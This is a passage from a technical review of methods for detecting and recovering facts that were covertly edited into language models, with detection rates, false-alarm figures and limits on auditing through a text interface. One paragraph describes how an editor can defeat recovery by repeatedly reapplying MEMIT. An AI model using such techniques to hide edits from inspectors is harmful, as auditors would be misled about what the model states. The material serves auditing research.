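3. Flag the fact as edited if too few of these tokenisations produce the recorded answer.
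4. For a flagged fact, try tokenisations from a second range of similarity, discard those that repeat the recorded answer, and take the most common remaining answer as the original.

The average F1 score for detection was 84.2 percent. The most common remaining answer was the original for 60.9 percent of facts, and the original was among the top five for 74.5 percent. On CounterFact, the test flagged 84 to 89 percent of edited facts and 14 to 17 percent of unedited ones. If only one of 10,000 facts had been edited, the test would raise about 1,500 false alarms. The false alarm rate could be higher in a real audit, because the model answered all the unedited test facts correctly. Ordinary mistakes may be less stable than correct answers and so more likely to look like edits.

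An editor can make this kind of recovery harder. When Baser and colleagues reapplied MEMIT to tokenisations that had escaped the edit, the share recovering the old answer fell from 32 to 4 percent after four rounds, but the side effects on related facts grew 8.6 times larger. The choice of layers also matters. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that other forms of questioning brought out the original answer less easily after fine-tuning only the MLP layers that look up a fact than after editing layers chosen by causal tracing.

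### Working through an interface

An inspector who can only submit text prompts cannot use most of these methods. MEMENTO requires feeding the model vectors in place of words, and Toketive requires control over tokenisation and access to hidden states. A hosted service normally accepts text and tokenises it itself.

The text prefix is the exception, but someone with access to the weights has to find it first, which took 1.4 to 6.3 hours on one data-centre graphics card. For a public model such as GPT-J, a researcher could make practice edits, run the search and publish the resulting string for others to paste before their questions. Nobody has shown that the string would still work if the hosted copy had been fine-tuned or had a hidden prompt.

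Training may depend less on the base model than the full method suggests. When Baser and colleagues removed the distillation term, recovery of MEMIT edits changed from 79 to 80 percent in GPT-2 XL, from 80 to 76 percent in GPT-J and from 84 to 83 percent in Llama 3. General text prediction got worse. In GPT-2 XL, the prefix raised perplexity 7.3-fold without the term and 1.7-fold with it. The text search uses the original answers to the practice facts but never the base model's probabilities. As with the mask, an inspector who has only the suspect weights could therefore train on practice edits made on top of them, though this too is untested.

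Even with a working prefix, the inspector would not know which facts someone had edited. The prefix also changes many answers in unedited models, often from wrong to right, so a changed answer may be a corrected mistake. The inspector would need a reliable source to decide between the two answers, and could have used that source to check the first answer.
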